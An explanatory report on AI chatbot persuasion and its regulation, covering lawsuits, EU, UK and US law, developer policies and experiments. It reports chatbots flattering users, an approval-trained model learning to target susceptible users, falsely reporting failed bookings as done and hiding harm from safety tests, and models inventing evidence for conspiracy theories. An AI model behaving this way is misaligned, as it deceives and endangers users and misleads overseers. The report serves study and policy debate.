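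OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The remaining 9% failure rate doesn't apply to the 1.2 million people in the table, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad replies.

If bad replies seriously harmed just 1 in 1,000 of the users who showed signs of suicidal planning, about 1,200 people would be harmed in a week. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real one.

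Eight U.S. states now allege that such harm has occurred. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

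OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it added that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. Florida had sued the company in June, and dozens of private lawsuits are under way.

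The states' claims are allegations. Even if courts accept them, lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people but not how often it happens. The claims do describe a harm that opinion experiments were not designed to find, in which a chatbot worsens someone's existing fear or impulse instead of persuading them of a new position.

### How training on approval can single people out

This can happen without the provider intending it. Chatbots often let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a provider can train its model to earn more approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from this training.

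The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. In one set of therapy-like conversations, a user might describe being tempted to take drugs. If all the simulated users approved of encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds.

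The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use details in the users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else sound advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training favors this. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

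| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

Singling out susceptible users gets the highest score. With 10 million users, this strategy would give harmful advice to 200,000 people, and the company would see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points. It would still score highest if only 1 user in 100,000 were susceptible, although the gain might then be too small to affect training.

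Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases and backfired in others. In one set of conversations, the model had learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. When trained with the filter, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

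The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is small compared with today's leading systems. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it.

Later events have made part of the concern more realistic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had helped weaken the model's protection against flattery. The update affected users generally, not just a vulnerable few.

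The 2026 conspiracy experiments give another reason to distrust user approval. People rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it had argued for a conspiracy theory than when it had argued against one, and their trust in AI also rose more. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would have rewarded the version that misled people.

### Measures that would catch each harm

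A typical persuasion experiment would miss the harm in the invented crisis case. With 3,000 people using the chatbot, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them would be harmed. Researchers would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one person who is harmed.

Even then, they could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible, because some people have a crisis without using one. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would have a crisis during the study anyway, and the chatbot adds another 1 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, an experiment would need about 16 million people in each group, more than the chatbot's entire user base.

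Studying only people at high risk would make this far easier. If all of these crises occurred among the 0.15% of users who showed warning signs, an experiment limited to those users would need about 23,000 people in each group. Giving half of them a chatbot believed to be harmful would be unethical, but researchers could give half of them additional safeguards and see whether fewer people in that half had a crisis.

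Finding those users is difficult. Suppose 150 people in 100,000 are in danger, and a detection system correctly flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people in danger and about 1,000 who are not. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations before using them to estimate a rate, and that would intrude on users' privacy.

Testers can detect targeted manipulation, as well as political slant, by comparing a chatbot's replies to accounts with different histories. If the chatbot encourages a lonely user who depends on it to do something dangerous, but doesn't encourage a user who doesn't depend on it and asks the same question, the difference will be obvious, even if few real users are like the first. This works only for the vulnerabilities that testers think to include. A developer can search more widely by examining the conversations it used for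 training, especially replies that users liked but an independent reviewer considers harmful.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. Tests like these measure what a chatbot writes, so researchers still need to follow users over time to find out what happens to them. For a chatbot that helps people quit smoking, the useful measures are whether users have quit after six months, whether they can manage without the chatbot, and whether they are glad they used it. Time spent with the chatbot is not a reliable measure, because it could rise while all three got worse.

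None of these measures would detect the referendum case, where no user is in distress and no conversation looks dangerous. Detecting it requires averaging across a very large number of people, or repeatedly testing whether the chatbot's answers favor one side.

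## Laws that depend on how many people a system reaches

Most rules about mass persuasion date from a time when few organizations could do it. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government require radio and television stations to carry replies from people they had attacked on air. The Court reasoned that frequencies were scarce and that a license for one station kept other speakers off that channel. Five years later, it refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers. American stations must still offer rival candidates equal opportunities to buy time, and they keep public files showing who asked to buy political advertising and at what price. The UK bans paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight, partly because of broadcasting's immediate and powerful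 effect.

Popular chatbots have audiences as large as any broadcaster's, but the other reasons for regulating broadcasters don't apply well to them. Chatbots are not scarce, because anyone can open a second one. A public file works for broadcast advertisements because each is a single item that the station can describe, but a chatbot writes a different text for each user, often in reply to something private. Equal time would also be hard to measure when users choose the subject.

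### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025, covers messages delivered "by any means." A message counts as political advertising if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or if it is designed to influence a vote or a law and is likely to do so. Normally, it must also be paid for, produced in-house or part of a wider campaign. The regulation exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

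The publisher has to label each advertisement as political and state who sponsored it, which vote it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A linked notice gives further details, including the amount spent. Online advertisements also go into a public archive.

The regulation also restricts targeting in online advertising. A campaign may use personal data to choose its audience only if people supplied the data themselves and gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, is illegal even with consent. A party can still send a newsletter to its own members, as long as it does not use their data to choose which of them receive it.

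The regulation restricts the use of data both to tailor arguments and to decide whom to contact. Tailored arguments added little in the largest experiments, but choosing whom to contact could matter much more in a close race.

Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025 because they considered the rules unworkable. Campaigns there may now rely more on ordinary posts and direct messages, which are harder for outsiders to track than ads in an archive.

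A message that a party paid to place in a chatbot would clearly be political advertising. The case would be harder if a provider secretly instructed its own chatbot to favor one side in a referendum, because no outside sponsor would have paid. The regulation's term "in-house activities" might cover this, but a regulator would have to show that the company designed the answers to influence the vote. An accidental slant, such as the one Fisher and colleagues found in a chatbot with no political instructions, would fall outside the definition.

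### ChatGPT and the 45-million threshold

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, depends much more directly on the distinction between public and private communication. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and, at their request, disseminates it to the public, which means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. This covers a public post but not an email to a list of chosen recipients. The distinction also applies within WhatsApp, which the European Commission has designated a very large platform because of its public channels, not its private messages.

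The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), these companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, undergo a yearly independent audit by an auditor they choose, give approved researchers access to internal data, and publish an archive of the advertisements they run.

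ChatGPT generates its own replies and mostly shows each one to a single person, so it does not fit the usual definition of a platform. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission instead designated it a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). No generative AI service had previously come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties do not yet apply.

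The law firm Burges Salmon contrasts ChatGPT with Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day because they spread users' content to the public. Reddit had 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, and Roblox had about 46.6 million, just over the threshold. ChatGPT had about 159 million, counting only its search function.

It is unclear whether the duties also apply to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The Next Web argues that they do not, which would leave emotional dependency and manipulative design uncovered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, but that its decision on ChatGPT does not appear to separate search from chat. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems,"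 which they think could include the chat function. The Commission will probably have to settle this as it supervises the company.

Even the narrower reading would help outsiders study political persuasion. OpenAI will have to assess risks to elections, and approved researchers will be able to request data to study those risks. Other researchers can get only data that is already public, which excludes private conversations. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT across Europe, and it will have to include those advertisements in its archive. The archive would not reveal a slant in ChatGPT's ordinary answers, since nobody pays to place them.

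Monthly user counts also leave out how long people spend with a service. Suppose 45 million people each use a search tool for one hour a month, while 5 million people each use a companion app for 60 hours. Only the search tool reaches the threshold, even though people spend 300 million hours a month with the companion app, nearly seven times as many as with the search tool.

### The AI Act's rules on manipulation and votes

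The EU AI Act's protections against manipulation apply regardless of audience size. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and if that choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that distort behavior in a harmful way by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

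Either ban can apply when there is only one victim. The Act's introductory text explains significant harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests. A chatbot that manipulated someone into giving up needed medicine would therefore fit this description much better than one that shifted a few thousand votes, even if those votes could change a government. Accurate, openly presented arguments are not manipulation under the Act, however many people they persuade.

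The word "purposefully" is another difficulty. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on user approval learned to single out susceptible users without anyone telling it to. The Act covers systems whose "objective" or "effect" is to distort behavior, which helps, but a company could still argue that it had not purposefully used a manipulative technique.

A different part of the Act requires disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers also have to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before that date had until December 2 to comply.

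The duty to label AI-written text for human readers is narrower. It applies to text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. If an AI writes a paragraph about a referendum, a website that publishes it without review has to label it, while a chatbot that gives it to one user has to disclose only that it is an AI.

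Neither duty requires an AI to disclose which side it is arguing for. A notice that says only "you are talking to AI" may do little to protect voters, since warnings of political bias made people harder to persuade but a chatbot's claim to be human made no difference.

The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behavior as high-risk. It leaves out tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for planning a campaign's schedule. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and register their systems. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties depend on what a system is intended for, so a campaign's persuasive agent would be covered even if it talked to only a few hundred people. A general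 chatbot that its provider does not intend for campaigning could talk to millions of voters and stay outside the category.

Reach matters again in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can underlie many different products. The most capable models have extra duties because they may pose "systemic risk," and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors that include its number of registered end users and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

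This count comes closer than the others to measuring correlated influence. If 10,000 companies each built a coach on the same model, each coach might fall below the Digital Services Act's user threshold, but their shared model would still meet the AI Act's test for reach. Meeting that test would be one reason to designate the model, but it wouldn't trigger designation automatically.

### Britain's gap for chatbots with no other users

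The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for services that let people share content or search the web. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A private companion chatbot can easily meet all three conditions, whether it has one user or several million.

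This gap affected how Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, handled Grok in early 2026. Ofcom investigated X over sexualized images that Grok had made. According to CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February not to investigate xAI, which supplied the standalone Grok app. The Act covered the images on X because users could share them with one another, but the rules Ofcom was enforcing did not cover the app.

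The UK government promised that month to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, lets ministers do so without another act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit certain serious offenses.

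The power itself places no new duties on chatbot companies. In a House of Lords debate in March, Baroness Kidron objected that the amendment creating the power did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She also pointed out that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, so a child entrapped by a chatbot would have "nowhere to turn."

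On December 8, ministers began consulting on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that they want to create a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap. The consultation ends on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

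The UK government's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), gives the privacy of chatbot conversations as a reason for acting. Chatbots talk to one person at a time, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. But the plan would not affect most of the persuasion that researchers have measured, because arguing for a candidate or a tax policy is legal, unlike encouraging suicide or some foreign interference in elections.

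### American rules for calls, texts and companions

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using them. The ruling applies no matter how many calls are made, and whether the voice delivers a recorded message or holds a conversation.

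An AI agent can usually text voters who never agreed to hear from it, but it would need their consent to phone them with a synthetic voice. The 1991 law restricts texts sent with an automatic dialing system, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts people from a list of registered voters usually isn't using such equipment. In 2025, the Court decided that trial courts need not follow the Commission's interpretation of the law, which makes the Commission's ruling on AI voices less secure.

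Federal election rules generally require campaign mailings and phone banks to state who paid for them once there are more than 500 "substantially similar" letters or calls within 30 days. Messages that differ only in the recipient's name or location still count as substantially similar. The rules do not address an AI that writes a new argument for every voter in pursuit of the same goal, and their definitions of mass mail and phone banks do not mention text messages.

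Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The law covers only bots on public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to ordinary text messages. A bot that discloses that it is a bot complies, regardless of what it argues or who is paying for it.

New York and California have gone further with companion chatbots, and their laws set no minimum number of users. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. California defines a companion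 chatbot partly by its ability to keep up a relationship over many conversations, an ability that most research on political persuasion has not tested.

### What brings each rule into effect

These laws use at least seven different triggers, and one conversation may set off several of them or none.

| Trigger | Examples | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users or messages | The EU's threshold of 45 million users; the U.S. threshold of 500 similar letters or calls | A small service that people use for many hours; messages that an AI writes separately |
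| Public dissemination | EU rules for online platforms; the UK's Online Safety Act | A private chatbot with a very large audience |
| Targeting | EU limits on personal data in online political advertising | The same persuasive conversation offered to everyone |
| Payment | Advertisement archives; U.S. broadcasters' public files | A provider that slants its own chatbot |
| Vulnerability of the user | The AI Act's ban on exploitation; state companion laws | A slight influence on ordinary adults |
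| Severity of harm | The AI Act's ban on manipulation | A small shift in a large number of votes |
| Purpose of influencing votes | The AI Act's high-risk category; California's bot law | An accidental slant in a general chatbot |

A trigger based on reach suits harms such as a changed election result, while one based on severity suits serious injuries to individuals.

### A campaign agent texting 50,000 voters

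Suppose a campaign buys a list of 50,000 undecided voters and has an AI agent send them all the same first text. The agent then writes separate replies to anyone who answers, always in support of the same candidate.

In the United States, the campaign would need permission for very little of this. The ruling on AI voices would not apply to text, and the campaign would not be using a random number generator. It would have to report its spending like any other campaign, but it would not have to disclose the agent's instructions or what the agent told anyone.

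In the EU, the first text would be political advertising, because a campaign sent it to win votes. It would need a label naming the sponsor, and the agent would have to make clear that it was an AI. It is uncertain whether one label would be enough for a long conversation, since lawmakers had fixed messages in mind. The purchased list would be the bigger problem, because these voters had not given the campaign their data or agreed to its use. The limits on online targeting would probably apply if the campaign used a messaging app. They apply less clearly to an ordinary text message, because they cover only online advertising, but general privacy law would still apply. From December 2027, the agent would also count as a high-risk AI system.

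The Digital Services Act would add almost nothing, because 50,000 private exchanges are not public dissemination and involve far fewer people than the law's threshold of 45 million users. This would be true even if the exchanges decided a local election.

British law would probably bar the campaign from sending even its first text. The UK's data protection regulator treats political messages as direct marketing, so a campaign generally needs the recipient's consent before texting them. This rule applies to each message, whether the campaign contacts one voter or 50,000. It protects people from unwanted contact, but not from what an agent might say once they have agreed to talk.

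None of these systems would give a rival a full record of the conversations. To protect voters' privacy, a law could instead require the campaign to file the agent's instructions, the opening text, a description of the audience and the amount spent. It could also require the campaign to keep a working copy of the agent for outsiders to test. They could then check, without reading anyone's messages, whether the agent promised different things to tenants and landlords.

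### A companion with one user

Suppose a small company builds an AI companion for one elderly woman, who talks to it every evening. It has learned that she fears being alone. When she mentions that her heart medicine makes her tired, it tells her that a real friend would want her to stop taking it, and she stops.

Rules about audiences and advertisements would not apply, but the AI Act's bans could, because the companion used her fear to push her into a choice that endangered her health. If it had repeated a mistaken medical claim without manipulating her or exploiting her age, the bans might not apply, even though the injury would be the same.

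She might then have a better chance with a compensation claim. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from December 9, 2026. An injured person can seek damages without proving that the company was careless, but would normally have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. She could claim only after being harmed, and she might not realize that the companion caused the harm.

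The UK's Online Safety Act would not cover the companion if it did not search the web or generate pornography. The planned changes might not help, because bad medical advice is not necessarily illegal content. Under the laws in New York and California, the company would have to tell her that the companion was not human and prepare for signs of suicidal thoughts, but giving up heart medicine because of tiredness might not look like one. She could still sue for negligence or under consumer protection law.

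If she had set up the companion herself with a free model on her own computer, she would also lose most of the remaining protections. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems do not apply to purely personal use, and there would be no companion company to sue. The model's developer might have some responsibility, but it would probably never learn what had happened.

### The case against more rules

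Free speech is the main legal objection to restricting persuasive AI, at least in the United States. Political argument has the strongest protection, and nothing in the Constitution makes an argument unlawful for being unusually convincing. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content in August 2025. A rule that restricted chatbots for being too persuasive would face similar challenges, and officials could use it against opponents whose arguments were persuading people.

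Courts have been more willing to accept disclosure rules. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending in elections but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring advertisers to identify themselves. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. But a campaign that uses a chatbot to express its own views has a much stronger claim to protection than a company whose companion chatbot encourages self-harm.

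Critics can also point out that researchers have found little persuasion outside paid experiments. At the reply rate seen in Wisconsin, the 50,000 texts would lead to about 450 conversations. Those conversations would win about 14 votes if they had the effect found in the American presidential experiment, or about 95 if they had the much larger effect of an open conversation about basic income. A small campaign could spend more on a new filing system than those votes were worth.

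This is a good argument against expensive rules for every campaign that uses a chatbot, but a much weaker one against rules on severe harm, which average effects do not measure. It also does not apply well to a provider with 100 million users, which does not need to get strangers to reply. Nobody outside such a company can currently measure its influence well, and rules that give researchers access to its data would help produce the evidence that critics say is missing.

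Compliance costs may also strengthen the largest companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers. The rules can also hurt new political parties. Those without a large membership lost a cheap way to reach voters when Google and Meta withdrew from political advertising in the EU. User thresholds reduce the burden on small firms, but a threshold on every rule would leave the woman with the companion unprotected. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring audits and data access only from services with large audiences, while banning seriously harmful manipulation even by a company with one customer.

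## How developers' rules and designs treat private and mass persuasion

AI companies can restrict persuasion without waiting for lawmakers, because they decide what their models will argue for and what customers may build with them. Some of their rules address depth (how strongly a model can influence one person). Others address reach or targeting, which is the use of information about a person or group to influence them.

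### OpenAI's rules for users and campaigns

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version lets a model write a persuasive speech for a candidate because the speech is for a broad audience, but it forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups." Neither users nor companies that build products on the model can turn off this rule.

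In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse and offer to write an untargeted letter. In another, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the rival without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate. The distinction between general and tailored arguments is a fine one, since OpenAI's own sample answer suggests points that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters."

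In the largest experiment, personalization increased a chatbot's persuasive effect by only about 5%, so an untargeted speech can be nearly as persuasive as a targeted one. The rule makes more sense as protection against exploitation, as in the letter about the neighbor's insecurities. The large experiments hardly tested exploitation of that kind.

OpenAI's rules for customers go further. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, ban political campaigning and lobbying, as well as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that campaigning means producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging." A campaign may use OpenAI's tools to summarize polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write mass texts, decide which voters get which message, or run a chatbot that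 talks to the public. Messages tailored to particular groups of voters are not allowed even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

"Scaled" here describes how a campaign makes and sends its messages more than how many people receive them. A candidate is allowed to use ChatGPT to draft a speech for 10 million television viewers, but a campaign is not allowed to use OpenAI's models for a chatbot that answers 200 voters in a council race. This makes some sense because rivals can hear the speech and answer it.

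OpenAI also keeps political advertisements out of ChatGPT, as its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed on October 20. Campaigns struggle to find an audience for their own chatbots, and this policy prevents political advertisers from buying access to ChatGPT's.

### What providers promise about their own influence

Rules for customers do not stop a provider from slanting its own chatbot. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026), OpenAI points to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. System messages are standing instructions like the one behind Grok's replies about South Africa. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't help the user.

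OpenAI's commitment on system messages addresses the risk of influencing many people at once, but it covers only deliberate changes to instructions in OpenAI's own products. Training can also introduce a slant by accident. A company that builds a coaching app on the same model can override its default objectivity with an explicit instruction, as long as the company follows the usage policies.

Anthropic deals with reach more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behavior it wants from its model Claude. The document lists the enormous number of people Claude talks to as one way it differs from a human professional. It also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so their choices are correlated and consistent mistakes add up. An accountant who reveals a preference for one candidate influences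 a few clients, but if Claude did the same, it could influence millions of people in the same direction.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer opinions on them. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses. This rule concerns the depth of Claude's influence on each person, so it would apply even if Claude had only one user. Anthropic uses the document in training, but training does not guarantee the intended behavior. Publishing it lets outsiders tell intended behavior from mistakes. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that such transparency will matter more "as AIs start to exert more influence in society."

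### Persuasion in frameworks for severe risks

Companies also publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they will test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included persuasion until version 2 (April 15, 2025) removed it. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

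OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle them through the Model Spec, its limits on campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

The framework does not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion may fail the severity criterion, because a manipulated referendum injures nobody directly. It may also fail immediacy, because opinions usually shift slowly and voters can sometimes reverse a decision. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is also hard to evaluate before release and that handling it through terms of service seemed reasonable.

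Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion is not even one of the framework's research categories. His criticism is stronger because OpenAI created those categories for risks that don't yet meet its criteria but could contribute to severe harm.

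The definition of severe harm also fits poorly with injuries spread across many private conversations. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1,200 people a week, as in the hypothetical calculation about users who show signs of suicidal planning, the total would reach the thousands within a month, even though no single event would look like a catastrophe.

Google moved in the opposite direction on September 22, 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

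Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), Google takes the scope of a deployment into account only after a model reaches the threshold. It considers a model that reaches none of its thresholds acceptable to release, however many people will use it, so a chatbot with a slight slant and a billion users could pass.

The manipulation threshold also concerns misuse by outsiders, so it does not cover a slant that Google added itself. A new instruction like Grok's would not normally lead to a new assessment either, because Google requires one only when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

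On March 26, 2026, Google DeepMind described its published tests of chatbot manipulation, in which only some of the chatbots are explicitly instructed to manipulate people. The tests measure efficacy (whether a model changes people's minds) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics). In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, models that used these tactics more often were not consistently more successful, so a company needs both measures. Neither measure shows how many people would have such a conversation outside the test.

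| Document | What it says about persuasion | What it mainly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Bars political content designed to manipulate a particular person or group | Targeting |
| OpenAI's campaign rules, 2026 | Bar automated campaign messages, public campaign chatbots and choosing who gets which message | Targeting and automated distribution |
| OpenAI's promise about system messages, March 2026 | Rules out deliberately slanting ChatGPT through its instructions | Reach |
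| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No longer tracks it | None of the three |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude, January 2026 | Rules out manipulation and discourages unprompted political opinions | Depth and reach |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Sets a threshold for highly manipulative models | Depth first, then reach |

### What an instruction to be accurate can do

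Costello and colleagues tested chatbot safeguards in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference in the first two experiments.

In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The instruction cut the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. It did not noticeably weaken the model's arguments against the theories.

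Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not do as it was told. In 14.8% of those where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started giving accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these figures nearly reproduce the measured average:

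0.852 × 7.6 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

Without the refusals, the instruction would have cut the effect only from 11.9 points to about 7.6. This estimate is rough because the model may have refused to defend the weakest theories.

The fourth experiment compared four leading models on 1,272 people. The researchers gave the models permission to invent evidence but left the models' ordinary safeguards in place.

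| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. A company can evidently build a powerful model that resists this kind of instruction, but three of the four companies had not done so. Anthropic's constitution puts great weight on honesty, so the result for Claude also shows that published principles are weak evidence of how a model will behave.

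Costello and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the models argued against the theories, the proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models argued for them, the largest rise was 8.8 points, for Claude, and even that could have been due to chance. People who privately come to believe a false theory may therefore not spread it much. But these were mock posts that nobody had to publish.

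Corrections after the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. But participants got them almost immediately, and outside an experiment a correction might come weeks later or never.

### Why true statements can still mislead

GPT-4o raised belief in the theories it promoted even when instructed to be accurate. An accuracy rule applies to each statement separately, but listeners draw conclusions from the statements as a whole and from what the speaker leaves out.

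Imagine a rumor that a listener thinks has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. There are 20 relevant facts. Four of them support the rumor, each doubling the odds, and 16 count against it, each halving them. Someone who heard all 20 would conclude that the rumor was almost certainly false. A chatbot that mentions only the four supporting facts multiplies the odds by 16, to 4 to 1:

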